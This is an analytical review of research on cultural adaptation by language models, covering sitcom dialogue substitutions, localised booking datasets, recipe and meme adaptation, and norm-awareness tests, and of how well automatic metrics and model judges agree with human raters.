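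Substitutes can be consistent with each other and still lose the joke. During a power cut, Joey explains that Chandler's old roommate was Jewish and these are the only candles they have, "so Happy Chanukah, everyone". Llama-3 70B made the roommate Hindu and changed the candles to diyas (small oil lamps) and Chanukah to Diwali. The original is funny because the candles are an unexpected thing for this household to have, but in most of India a Hindu roommate with diyas would be ordinary.

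A chain of references can also run through several episodes. Llama-3 8B gave the name Rohan to both Monica's Paul and Paolo, the Italian boyfriend of her friend Rachel. Each choice is reasonable in its own conversation, but a viewer of the whole series would conclude that the two women were seeing the same man. The test cannot detect this because the models adapted and the judge rated each conversation separately.

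### More than 99 percent correct

Mixtral also judged whether each edit made sense in its context. It accepted 99.05 percent of the edits by Llama-2 70B, 99.79 percent of those by Llama-3 8B and 99.87 percent of those by Llama-3 70B. In total, it rejected roughly 64 edits across 3,330 adapted dialogues. Yet Singh and colleagues conclude that models often fail to reason about cultural objects, which makes dialogues incoherent and often loses the original message.

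Part of the explanation is that an edit can fit its own sentence but leave the surrounding conversation incoherent. For example, "Bikano is a strong brand" makes sense on its own. Singh and colleagues warn that ratings of single edits may not reflect the entire dialogue.

The errors they do report are plain. Paul suggests getting back at a former partner by breaking something valuable of hers, and Monica interrupts with "leg?" Llama-2 70B changed the leg to a bindi, the decorative dot that many Indian women wear on the forehead. A bindi can't be broken, and legs aren't specific to any culture. When Monica asks Paul whether he wants to spell something out with noodles, two models replaced the noodles with naan, a flatbread, and the third with gulab jamun, a round sweet in syrup. Neither works well for forming letters. Noodles are common in India, and elsewhere Llama-3 8B correctly replaced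 some Japanese instant noodles with Maggi, a brand popular in India.

The 99 percent figure is the less convincing of the two findings. The team compared Mixtral with people only on ratings of whole dialogues, so nobody knows how many bad edits it let through. The claim that models "often" lose the message also needs better support, because the average content scores were above 4 and the published failures are selected examples. Human raters could settle this by counting how many jokes and arguments still work in a random sample.

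### One country, many cultures

Singh and colleagues tested only one pair of cultures, American and Indian, so their scores may not hold for other pairs. They also used nations to stand for cultures, which they acknowledge favours what is popular nationally over local subcultures.

In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) examined what models leave out when they adapt text for India. They collected 8,817 cultural items and recorded which of India's 36 states and territories each came from. Seven small open models then adapted American texts, mostly school maths problems but also 100 everyday dialogues. The dishes that Google's Gemma 2 2B chose came mainly from four states, including Punjab and Maharashtra. None came from the north-east, so someone in Assam could find the adapted version foreign too. The team found similar imbalances for other kinds of items.

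The adaptation score is the share of a model's replacements that appear in the collection. Replacing a turkey with a rickshaw would therefore count as a success if rickshaws were in the collection. On the maths problems in English, the tiny Llama-3.2 1B had the highest share of exact matches, 93 percent, but five Indian raters gave its adaptations an average of 0.75 out of 5 for cultural relevance, the lowest of any model. Counting the Indian words a model adds therefore seems no better a guide to quality than counting the American words it removes.

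In one problem, Billy sells DVDs and has eight customers on Tuesday. Llama-3.1 8B changed him to Rohan, who sells CDs and has eight customers on Diwali. Sahoo and colleagues point out that selling CDs has no meaningful connection to the festival. The model substituted an Indian name and an Indian occasion without adapting the activity to the occasion.

### Swapping local names into bookings

Researchers who build booking assistants faced the same difficulty before the *Friends* study. Many relied on MultiWOZ, a collection of English conversations in which someone asks for a restaurant, hotel or train in Cambridge. These conversations are still about Cambridge when translated into Chinese, so they are of little use for building an assistant for Shanghai.

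In *GlobalWoZ*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2021) automated the substitution. They replaced the names and addresses in MultiWOZ with placeholders such as "attraction-name" and translated the remaining text with Google Translate. They then filled the placeholders with randomly chosen places from Shanghai, Barcelona and Jakarta. Professional translators corrected 500 of the machine-translated conversations for testing.

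Other versions set the dialogue in a place where its language isn't the local one. A Chinese visitor to London may prefer to say "British Museum" in English in the middle of a Chinese sentence, because that is the name to search for or show to a passer-by, so the right adaptation is to keep the English name.

The local names made a large difference. When tested on conversations in the local language about local places, an assistant trained on the English conversations correctly identified everything the user wanted 1.3 percent of the time. Training on fully translated conversations raised this to 3.7 percent, and training on translated conversations with local names raised it to 29 percent. Some of this gain may come from using the same lists of places for training and testing. Unlike the *Friends* test, this experiment measures whether an assistant understands conversations that someone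 else has localised, not whether it can choose substitutes itself.

Choosing substitutes at random broke links between references, as in Joey's speech. In *Multi3WOZ*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that the places in GlobalWoZ often didn't match what the user had asked for, so they paired each place in Cambridge with one in Dubai, Paris or Ankara that had the same fixed properties, such as price range. A user who asks for somewhere expensive is still offered an expensive place.

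Some items had no suitable equivalent. The team removed postcodes from the Arabic version because they matter little in Dubai, and replaced nightclubs with waterparks out of respect for local culture. Both are attractions, so the booking conversation still works, but people visit them at different times of day and often with different company. Dubai does have nightclubs, so the change reflects a view of what a polite conversation there should mention.

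### Writing from an outline

Matching places more carefully doesn't fix the wording of a translated conversation. In *Cross-Lingual Dialogue Dataset Creation via Outline-Based Generation*, Majewska, Razumovskaia and colleagues (2022) discarded the English sentences and reduced each turn to a short instruction, such as "Express the desire to search for roundtrip flights", with details such as the destination and airline. Native speakers of Arabic, Indonesian, Russian and Swahili then wrote conversations from these instructions and chose local details. In one Russian version, a flight to Seattle with American Airlines became a flight to Stavropol with S7. The resulting dataset is called COD, and Multi3WOZ later used the same method on a much larger scale.

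To test the method, the team also had professionals translate the same conversations into Russian. Fifteen Russian speakers compared pairs of excerpts and found the version written from an outline more natural in 80 percent of the comparisons. Writing it took no longer than translating. But that version had both new wording and Russian names, while the translation kept names such as Alma Apartments and prices in dollars, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

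The translations also made a language-understanding program look better than it was. In the development set, it recognised what the user wanted 48 percent of the time in the professional translations and 40 percent of the time in the conversations written from outlines. In the test set, the figures were 35 and 32 percent. Translated sentences are easier for the program because they stay closer to the English on which its training data was based.

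Even the new conversations use situations taken from English. Majewska and colleagues note that some of these situations, such as making a public money transfer, are much less likely in certain communities.

### Giving the outline to a model

Language models can now do the writers' part. In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting*, Vasselli, Kardinata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o convert each turn into an outline, adapt the details and write the new dialogue. In one example, a waiter says that a restaurant is famous for its Cuervo Gold margaritas. The outline contains only the speaker's purpose (to inform), the subject (the restaurant) and what the restaurant is famous for. GPT-4o changed the drink to a Negroni and then wrote the line in Italian.

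The team first compared the details GPT-4o changed with those people had changed in COD. People had also changed 88.5 percent of the details GPT-4o changed, but GPT-4o missed about a quarter of the details people had changed. This comparison measures whether GPT-4o changed the same details as people, not whether it chose good substitutes. A check of the Indonesian versions found that all 66 city names were correct, but only 17 of 26 musicians and 16 of 24 film titles were.

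Two native speakers of each language then compared the finished dialogues with professional translations, and with versions that GPT-4o had translated and localised from a single instruction. The table shows how often one version felt more Italian, German or Chinese to them than the other. The remaining answers were ties.

| Language | Outline / professional translation | Outline / single instruction |
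|---|---|---|
| Italian | 85% / 3% | 63% / 10% |
| German | 72% / 2% | 60% / 18% |
| Chinese | 69% / 9% | 55% / 18% |

The comparison with the translators is a little unfair, because they were trying to preserve the original and the raters never saw it, so a version that dropped something important would not be rated lower for it. The second comparison is more informative, because the same model was told to localise in both cases. With a single instruction, it often left references unchanged, including the margaritas. Separating the cultural decision from the writing helped, as it did in the tests with milk toast and with notes on novels.

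An outline suits a booking, where the speaker's request is mostly what matters, but it would suit a sitcom badly. An outline of the argument about Mr. Salty might record that Joey disagrees and considers one snack tougher than another, but it could easily omit that Mr. Salty is a sailor, which is what makes the line funny.

### Choosing what to keep

Recent datasets still combine substitution and rewriting. Al Kautsar, Candra and colleagues (2025) built *SEADialogues* from 300 scenarios with gaps, such as a family trip to a place still to be named. They filled the gaps from lists of local items, using rules to ensure, for example, that Jakarta appears only with Indonesia. Models then wrote whole conversations in eight Southeast Asian languages. The team argues that replacing names alone overlooks deeper differences, including how people communicate. But their own scenarios are shared between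 countries, so a Thai and a Vietnamese conversation can start from the same idea.

*PILAPS* (2026) tests whether models understand implied meaning in English and Chinese. Its short items are adapted from English, while its extended dialogues were developed separately in each language. For metaphors, the instructions tell a model to identify the underlying comparison before translating it. That step might have preserved the metaphor in Joey's ice cream speech, which depends more on one kind of food having many varieties than on any particular dessert.

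Other researchers study cultural adaptation without focusing on references. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models adjust their style to the situation and the relationship between the speakers, and found that leading models struggled. *HiCAP* (2026) also treats cultural adaptation as adjusting language and ways of interacting to people's values and expectations. The *Friends* test leaves little room for such adjustments. It requires one new line for each old one, which fixes who speaks and how often, so a model can't add a round of greetings or a polite refusal.

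None of these studies repeats the *Friends* test with newer models. Singh and colleagues left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because of their budget and a preference for open models, so their scores cover only Llama models released in 2023 and 2024. The best recent evidence on comic dialogue comes from a translation study, *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026), which covers 71 lines that Russian speakers still quote from five Soviet comedies. The researchers chose the lines from an online poll of viewers' favourites.

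In one film, a kindly kindergarten director playing the wolf in a children's show introduces himself with a menacing rhyme. Without help, models almost always translated the words accurately but lost the rhyme, which made the joke work. When given a short explanation of why the line matters, Claude Opus 5.5 produced a rhyming couplet. Across the films, such explanations helped older models a little and the newest ones much more. With this help, GPT-6 Sol came close to the approved translations on most of the films, according to human raters.

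The models were less reliable at working out the difficulty on their own. Even with web searches, they found most but not all of the famous lines, and their own explanations helped less than explanations a person had checked. The *Friends* test combines these skills because the models received the dialogues without the annotators' marks, so the percentage of items edited can't show which skill a model lacks.

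## Do the scores agree with human judges?

Researchers score adapted texts in three ways. A program can compare the text with a reference, which treats one human-written answer as correct and gives others credit only for resembling it. A language model given written instructions can accept many different answers, but its scores are useful only if they agree with readers' judgments. Human raters can also accept many answers, but a few raters have to represent the whole audience for their scores to be useful.

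The first two methods are cheaper substitutes for the third, human evaluation. Singh and colleagues, who used a model judge for the *Friends* dialogues, write that nothing replaces human evaluation but that large cross-cultural studies cost too much. Researchers therefore usually ask people to rate a sample, then check whether the cheaper scores agree with those ratings.

### One reference, several right answers

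Three automatic measures appear often in these tests. BLEU counts the single words and runs of two to four words that a text shares with the reference. ChrF does the same with runs of characters, so "ride" earns some credit where the reference has "rides". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, in its context, into a list of numbers and matches words whose numbers are similar, so it can recognise a synonym that looks nothing like the word in the reference.

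Kabir and colleagues give the example "The family is planning a long drive to relax after a hectic week". For Bengali readers, a writer could replace the long drive with rickshaw rides and street food, or keep it, since city families now take long drives too. They consider both valid and regard such differences as cultural pluralism, not mistakes. Their annotators still had to settle on an answer, and a program scores each model by its BERTScore against that answer.

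BLEU is easier to work out by hand and shows the problem. Suppose the reference replaces "a long drive" in the English sentence with "rickshaw rides and street food", but a model keeps the original phrase. The model's sentence shares 10 of its 13 words with the reference, 8 of its 12 two-word runs, 6 of its 11 three-word runs and 4 of its 10 four-word runs. Multiplying these four fractions and taking the fourth root gives 0.58. A penalty for being shorter than the reference reduces this to 0.50, or 50 on the usual 0–100 scale.

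| The family is planning … | BLEU if the reference has rickshaw rides | BLEU if the reference has the long drive |
|---|---|---|
| a long drive | 50 | 100 |
| rickshaw rides and street food | 100 | 49 |
| rickshaw rides and street fights | 80 | 49 |

The absurd version with street fights scores 30 points higher than a valid answer against the first reference because it copies more of that reference's wording. It ties with the sensible rickshaw version when scored against the second reference.

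Most of the score comes from words that did not need adapting, so Kabir and colleagues give more weight to a separate BERTScore for the item alone. This score leaves out those words but depends even more on the single reference, since "long drive" and "rickshaw rides and street food" have no words in common. BERTScore may give some credit because both are outings. It will probably also give some credit to a model that has a family in Bangladesh decorate for Durga Puja instead of Eid-ul-Fitr, because both are festivals.

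BLEU can use several references at once, so adding the second answer as another reference would solve the problem for this pair. But a model whose answer has the family going on a picnic would then lose points instead.

### Automatic measures and whole recipes

Cao and colleagues warned that a fixed reference misses other legitimate ways to adapt a recipe. To check how much this mattered, they calculated how closely scores from five automatic measures rose and fell with people's ratings of the recipes (their correlation).

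Kendall's tau measures how well two scorers agree on the order of texts. It is the share of text pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. A value of 1 means they agree on every pair, and 0 means they agree and disagree equally often. The table shows the values for cultural appropriateness.

| Measure | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
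| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| ChrF | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L (longest sequence of shared words) | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Smatch (diagrams of who does what to what) | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The best value, 0.27, means that the measure and the rater agree on about 63 in 100 pairs, excluding ties, compared with 50 by chance. Smatch compares diagrams that a program draws from each text, and the program often analyzed recipes incorrectly, for example by treating the verbs "oil" and "grease" as objects.

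The measures did not do much better on other qualities. Their correlations with grammar ratings ranged from 0.02 to 0.35. Cao and colleagues say that cultural appropriateness correlated least with most of the measures, but their figures show this in only five of the ten comparisons. The ratings may partly explain the low correlations, because a single strict or careless rater per recipe would lower the correlation even for a perfect measure. The measures also compared the English recipes with references that raters liked less than GPT-4's versions.

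The choice of measure can even reverse a result. In Chinese, existing recipes found by title scored 32.8 on BLEU, compared with 21.1 for GPT-4's recipes, but GPT-4 led on BERTScore by 77.8 to 68.4. The human raters agreed with BERTScore, preferring GPT-4's recipes on all four of their criteria.

### A judge that nearly always agrees

Agreement with human judges is highest for CAMT. Yao and colleagues had a native Chinese speaker assess 200 English-Chinese translations from eight set-ups, five of which were GPT-3.5 with different prompts. The speaker judged whether each culture-specific item was translated accurately and whether it was easier to understand than in the reference. GPT-4o also answered the second question, and its answers produce the PTA score.

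The figures here are Pearson correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 would mean that the two sets of scores fall on a rising straight line. GPT-4o's verdicts correlated with the speaker's at 95.7. For the accuracy of items, CSI-Match, which compares spellings, had a slightly higher correlation than GPT-4o, at 88.7 against 87.1.

These figures need some caution, because even BLEU, which counts shared words, reached 86.2 on the question of which rendering is easier to understand. It is hard to see how it could predict that so well for single translations. The team probably compared averages for the eight set-ups, since PTA is a share of wins, which describes a system more naturally than a single sentence, but their description of the check doesn't confirm this. Averaging would largely cancel out chance errors, so any measure that could distinguish a strong system from a weak one would do well.

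Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they annotated the data themselves and knew the study's aims. Someone who helped decide that "cornmeal porridge" is a better translation than a transliteration of "polenta" will tend to agree with a judge given the same instructions. Another Chinese reader might prefer the transliteration. With only one speaker annotating, there is no way to know how often two readers would have disagreed.

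### Agreement about *Friends*

Singh and colleagues had people from India rate 100 adapted dialogues from 1 to 5, using the same criteria as Mixtral, the model they used as a judge. They then compared the average human ratings with Mixtral's.

| Quality | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.63 |
| Localisation | 0.60 |
| Stereotyping | 0.47 |
| Content preserved | 0.39 |
| Offensiveness | 1.00 |

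The perfect correlation for offensiveness is the least informative. Mixtral's average offensiveness score was between 1.00 and 1.01 for each of the three models, where 1 means no offence, so almost every dialogue must have received a 1. Suppose that people and Mixtral both gave 99 dialogues a 1 and the same other dialogue a 2. Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, would be 1. If they each gave the 2 to a different dialogue, tau would be about zero. The result could therefore depend on one dialogue, and it can't show whether Mixtral would recognise offensive content if there were more of it.

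The lowest value, 0.39 for content preserved, matters more because loss of the original message is one of the failures that Singh and colleagues report. To score it, a judge has to notice that a joke is missing or an argument no longer makes sense. Leaving ties aside, 0.39 means that people and Mixtral put about 70 of every 100 pairs in the same order.

All 100 dialogues came from Llama-2 70B, which changed the fewest references of the three models, so the check covered only the mildest adaptations. It is unknown whether Mixtral is as reliable on Llama-3 8B's heavily rewritten versions, where stereotyping was more common.

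Singh and colleagues chose correlation over exact agreement because they wanted to know whether people and Mixtral ranked the dialogues alike. Correlation makes sense for comparing models, but a judge that scored every dialogue one point higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. The check is therefore little evidence that the scores themselves, such as an average of 4.56 for content preserved, are accurate.

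### Giving the judge a reference

A reference translation can help a model score other translations even when it is a poor standard by itself. Yuan and colleagues tested this with CanMT, the collection of sentences from novels. Two professional bilingual annotators scored 100 translations in each of the 12 directions, and GPT-5-nano scored the same translations with and without the published translation as a reference. The table shows Kendall's tau between the model's scores and the annotators' scores.

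| Quality | Between the two people | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Functional equivalence | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Fidelity | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Naturalness | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The reference improved agreement on all five qualities, though only by 0.02 to 0.05. Yuan and colleagues explain that it gives the judge an accepted rendering of each item and a factual baseline for spotting small errors. Agreement on fidelity rose the most, which fits their explanation.

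Showing the judge a reference answer can mislead it when several answers are good. The same judge marked down the Chinese unit *jin* when it had no published translation to compare against, but accepted it when it had one. Many items in a novel have an established translation, so a reference will often move the judge's score in the right direction. But a judge shown only the rickshaw version of the family's weekend might mark down the long drive.

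GPT-5-nano's scores seem to agree with human scores about as well as the human scores agree with each other, but the comparison favours the judge. Before testing it, the team dropped every case in which the two annotators differed by more than two points out of seven, and averaged their scores for the rest. The judge was therefore tested on clearer cases, and against a steadier human score, than either annotator was.

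The team also had three models rescore about 1,400 translations and compared the results with GPT-5-nano's original scores. For cultural adaptation, Kendall's tau was 0.62 for GPT-5-nano itself, 0.58 for Grok 4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on a particular judge. But all three values are higher than the 0.39 between GPT-5-nano and people. Models may agree with each other partly because they make the same mistakes, so a second model judge can't replace human readers.

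### Where judges and people disagree most

In CanMT, the judge was weakest on cultural adaptation, and a study of memes found the same. In *TransMeme*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that adapts memes between Chinese and English by rewriting the caption and sometimes changing the picture. In one case, it replaced a red envelope, a traditional Chinese way to give money, with the record of a money transfer.

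Five bilingual annotators and the model Qwen3.5-plus rated the output of four systems for 200 memes. Spearman's correlation (Pearson's applied to ranks) between the model's ratings and the annotators' was 0.80 for preserving the intent of the meme, 0.79 for the quality of expression and 0.78 for the match between text and picture, but 0.69 for cultural adaptation. The model's ratings for adaptation also differed most from the human average, by 0.79 of a point on a five-point scale.

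The annotators also agreed with each other least about adaptation, scoring 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for the other qualities. Some of the judge's difficulty therefore comes from the question itself, because people who know both cultures can reasonably disagree about whether an English-speaking audience needs the envelope replaced.

Even 0.69 probably overstates how well the judge would do with systems closer in quality. The four systems had average human scores of 4.1, 3.1, 1.8 and 1.2, and separating the best from the worst takes little cultural insight. When the judge ranked the four versions of a single meme, its average Kendall's tau with the human ranking was only 0.42, although it picked the same winner as the annotators for 89 percent of the memes. The judge is therefore useful for finding a clearly better system, but less useful for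 measuring a small improvement.

The winning system and the judge both used Qwen models, so the judge may have been biased towards that system. The human raters also preferred it by a wide margin, so the main result doesn't depend on the judge. The evidence for the system's step of planning cultural changes is weaker. When Zheng and colleagues compared versions with and without this step, a Qwen model preferred the version with it for 180 of 181 memes, but they report no human ratings for that comparison.

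The *Friends* study is an exception, because Mixtral agreed with people better on localisation than on content or stereotyping. The localisation score measured how thoroughly a dialogue fits an Indian audience. A rater can largely judge this by noticing Indian names and foods, which is easier than deciding whether a particular substitute suits its readers.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Study | Automatic score | Human raters | What they rated | Correlation |
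|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Five measures using a reference | One per recipe version | Cultural appropriateness | Kendall, 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o | One | Which rendering is easier to understand | Pearson, 0.96 |
| Singh and colleagues | Mixtral | Three | Localisation | Kendall, 0.60 |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | Two | Cultural adaptation | Kendall, 0.39 |
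| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-plus | Five | Cultural adaptation | Spearman, 0.69 |

Kendall's tau is usually lower than Pearson's correlation for the same data. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a Kendall value of 0.63 corresponds to a Pearson value of about 0.84. The reported correlations therefore don't show that GPT-4o judges culture more than twice as well as GPT-5-nano.

The questions differ too, and choosing the clearer of two renderings is easier than placing one translation on a seven-point scale. The samples also differ. A judge will look better on a mixture of excellent and hopeless texts than on texts of similar quality, and better against the average of five people than against one. A fair comparison would require running all the judges on the same texts with the same raters.

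### What a sound scoring set-up needs

Raters scoring an adaptation need to be told its purpose and audience. Otherwise, two raters may disagree about the long drive only because one imagines a magazine for families in Dhaka and the other a novel about Americans. If they work from the same brief, any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about culture.

The evaluation also needs several raters from the target culture for each text, preferably ones who didn't design the test. Publishing how well the raters agree gives readers a standard for judging the automatic scores. A Kendall value of 0.39 for an automatic score looks poor by itself, but less so when two professionals reach only 0.42 with each other. If the test uses reference answers, each item should have more than one, and raters should be able to add good answers that the references missed.

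Researchers should check a model judge against human judges on the same kind of text, pair of cultures and question they will use it for. They should report its agreement on single texts separately from its agreement on system averages, and how far its scores are from the human ones. For rare faults such as offensiveness, a count of how many the judge flagged and missed would be more useful than a correlation. Researchers can also plant errors, such as the family's street fights, and check whether the judge flags them.

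The check also has to be repeated as models improve, because a judge that could distinguish NLLB from GPT-3.5 may not distinguish two current models whose mistakes are fewer and subtler.

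## Which cultural differences do these tests leave out?

Researchers using translation, recipe adaptation and dialogue substitution give a model a finished text and ask for a new version. These tests work well for foods, festivals and place names. Many other cultural differences never appear in such a text, or appear without any word that an annotator could mark.

### Norms that no single word carries

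None of the words in "Dinner is at seven" belongs to one culture, so the sentence contains no culture-specific item and a literal translation would get full marks. Yet in some places guests should arrive at exactly seven, while in others the host would be embarrassed to see anyone before half past. XCR-Bench includes norms from Hall's less visible levels of culture, but only where a word or phrase in the sentence points to them.

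Researchers can test norms more directly by putting a model in a situation where it might break one. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,060 such scenarios covering 60 countries. Its facts about etiquette and important dates come from the Cultural Atlas, an online reference work. Its values come from World Values Survey statements that more than 80 percent of a country's respondents agreed with.

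One model plays a character who knows these facts and tries to provoke a cultural conflict. The model being tested plays another character, who has a goal but doesn't receive the facts. In one scenario, Jim from Thailand and Sasha from Morocco have to finish a project with Mary, who is Dutch. The tested model plays Sasha, and the conversation has three steps:

1. Jim suggests working overtime from 25 to 28 April. Sasha should notice that one of these days is a problem for Mary.
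2. Jim asks whether everyone will be comfortable working on 27 April. Sasha should know that this is King's Day, a Dutch national holiday.
3. Jim proposes overtime on the holiday anyway. Sasha should recognise that people in the Netherlands value their leisure time, and find another plan.

GPT-4o judged the conversations. On a sample of 450, its verdicts matched human ones more than 88 percent of the time. The table shows how often five of the 14 models succeeded.

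| Model | Noticed the problem | Knew the custom or date | Knew the value | Reached the goal without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 58% | 45% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 53% | 41% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 61% | 31% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 50% | 37% | 49% |
| Llama 2 70B | 22% | 22% | 21% | 34% |

In nearly all the other conversations, the model pursued its goal without regard for the other person's culture. Each model gave up its goal to avoid a conflict in at most 2 percent of conversations.

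The last column overstates the models' cultural awareness, because by the third step Jim has already hinted at the problem and mentioned the holiday. A model that found another day at that point might still have booked the overtime if Jim had said nothing. All the conversations are in English, and the newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from April 2025.

### Indirectness and politeness

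A Japanese colleague who answers a request with "That may be a little difficult" usually means no. A translator can get every word right and still leave an English-speaking reader waiting for a final answer. The reply's meaning depends on who is speaking to whom, which a test of single sentences doesn't specify. If the reference translation is also literal, a program that compares translations against it would give the misleading version a perfect score.

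Most of these tests leave out implied meanings, though *Beyond Literal Translation* and *PILAPS* include them. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* that models often flatten or distort politeness and intimacy when they translate, particularly in non-Western languages.

Changes in tone matter in practice because researchers often build a dataset for a new language by translating an English one and keeping its labels. If a translation makes a mildly sad post sound desperate, the original label becomes wrong. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with XCR-Bench, tested for this effect using English tweets that people had labelled for four degrees of depression or four kinds of irony. Six systems translated the tweets into Bengali and Greek. Three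 language models then labelled the translations by majority vote, and native speakers settled unclear cases.

In GPT-4.1 Mini's Bengali translations, 86 percent of the tweets labeled severely depressed kept that label, compared with 52 percent of those labeled mildly depressed and 44 percent of those labeled not depressed. The researchers conclude that translation makes people sound more depressed than they are.

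To support that conclusion, the team would need to report how the same labellers rated the English originals, and it doesn't. The labellers may simply see more depression than the original annotators did. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), a test of whether one sentence follows from another, does include such a comparison. Its annotators relabelled samples in both languages and matched the original labels 71 percent of the time in English and 63 percent in Burmese. Most of the Burmese mismatches would therefore have appeared without translation.

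For comparison, the team also translated product reviews, which it considered culturally neutral. Positive and negative reviews kept their labels about 90 percent of the time or more. But telling positive reviews from negative ones is easier than grading depression in any culture, and neutral reviews kept their label less than half the time.

Individual translations are better evidence that tone can change. In one condition, the researchers told the models to translate as if they were a person of a certain age, class and education from the target country. "I feel uneasy" became "this is driving me crazy", and a mention of suicide became "dark thoughts". Such versions may sound more natural, but they would mislead a doctor about how ill the writer was. Overall, the labels matched very slightly less well with these instructions than with a plain request to translate.

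### Noticing without being told to adapt

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a card to go with a clock they are giving a Chinese friend as a housewarming present. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a dying relative. A helpful reply would mention this before offering a verse. The person didn't ask about culture, and would probably have chosen another present if they had known about the association.

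The usual tests skip this step, because their instructions tell the model to adapt a recipe or to replace references that are foreign to India. The first step of SocialCC comes closer to testing it. Like GPT-3.5 with milk toast, GPT-4o had knowledge that it didn't use. It identified the relevant custom or date in 61 percent of conversations once the other character had questioned it, but detected the problem unprompted in only 45 percent.

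GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B detected problems more often than they could identify the relevant fact. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two friends choose flowers for a Dutch woman in hospital. Models that couldn't identify chrysanthemums as a mourning flower in the Netherlands avoided them anyway, because of their association with death in China. The researchers regard this as a higher level of competence, but it could also be ordinary caution about flowers. Every scenario is designed to contain a conflict, so a model that flagged every gift and date would probably score well. Adding harmless gifts to the test would show how often models raise false alarms.

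Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Reading between the Lines*, did count false alarms. They showed English book reviews from Goodreads to 50 people in India, Mexico and the United States, and asked them to highlight anything they didn't understand. In an earlier trial, they had asked people to mark what was unfamiliar because of their culture, but participants found this hard because they had to guess where the review came from and then generalise about their own country.

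In 83 percent of the reviews, at least one reader marked something the team classed as cultural. Indian readers often marked Al Gore and Hemingway, while Mexican and American readers had trouble with an Indian expression, "topper from engineering institute". The figure doesn't apply to reviews in general, because the team had picked reviews where GPT-3.5 found an unfamiliar item.

GPT-4o then had to list the culture-specific items that a reader from a given country, with a given taste in books, might find hard. It found about 65 percent of the passages that such readers had marked as difficult and the team had classed as cultural, but only about 49 percent of the passages it listed were among them. When the team pooled all the readers, 83 percent of the listed passages matched something that at least one reader had found hard, for cultural or other reasons. The model was apparently better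 at spotting difficult passages than at predicting who would have trouble with them. The team had also told it to look for cultural items, so the study doesn't show whether it would have offered help unasked.

### Items that should stay foreign

An exchange student in Texas writes home to Delhi that everyone went to a baseball game on Saturday. Changing baseball to cricket would make the email easier to read but no longer true.

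A model could do well on the *Friends* study's editing score by replacing every item, and on the retention score in *YRC-Bench* by keeping every item. To test whether a model can judge when to replace an item, researchers would have to mix texts in which an item should stay with texts in which it should go, and tell the model what each text is for.

Other items have no acceptable counterpart. Kabir and colleagues let the XCR-Bench annotators label an item "non-transferable" if it conflicts with local norms. Their example is "They met through a dating app", which may not work in some Arab settings. An annotator could replace the app with a matchmaking aunt, but the sentence would then describe a different kind of couple. The models, however, had to adapt every sentence.

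In *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, a test that deliberately includes concepts without exact equivalents in another language. It covers 210 concepts in Chinese and Spanish, sorted by how closely they match. The Chinese *guójiā* overlaps with both *nación* (nation) and *Estado* (state) but is not interchangeable with either. *Yuan*, roughly the fate that brings people together, has no real counterpart in Spanish, and the researchers warn against equating it with *destino* (destiny).

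The 4,530 questions made from these concepts are set in situations such as food festivals and art exhibitions. Most are multiple choice, a fifth are true or false, and the rest need a short written answer. Many of the wrong options reflect common cultural misunderstandings. Without background information, the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 0.41 out of 1 in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.40 in Chinese and 0.25 in Spanish.

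Guo and colleagues conclude that models lack the basic understanding that such situations require. But some scores are too low for that to explain them. A small Llama model averaged 0.04 in Chinese and 0.03 in Spanish, whereas guessing on the true-or-false questions alone should have earned it about 0.10. The researchers counted missing answers as wrong, so the model may often have failed to answer in the required format. If larger models sometimes did the same, their scores also understate what they know. Keeping concepts that have no counterpart is still valuable, because a test built from matched pairs has to drop them or force a match.

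### Differences within a country

Most tests treat each country as one culture, although XCR-Bench has separate Bengali versions for India and Bangladesh. This leaves out regional differences within a country. For example, "Come for dinner on Sunday" can mean a midday meal in northern England and an evening meal in the south. A test with a single reference for Britain would count one of these meanings as a mistake.

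In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) examined the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. They found that 36 percent of the papers defined cultures by nationality, and 28 percent said that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group.

SocialCC has the same weakness. If just over 80 percent of Dutch respondents value leisure highly, almost one in five may not. Mary might be happy to work on King's Day in exchange for a free Friday. To earn the point, Sasha has to assume that Mary shares the majority's view, although a colleague could ask her.

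The Goodreads study shows how much readers from one country can differ. Saha and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement among readers from the same country about which passages were hard was between 0 and 0.06. On culturally difficult passages, it was higher but still very low, between 0.11 and 0.14. The Americans agreed more with Indian and Mexican readers than with one another about which reviews were hard.

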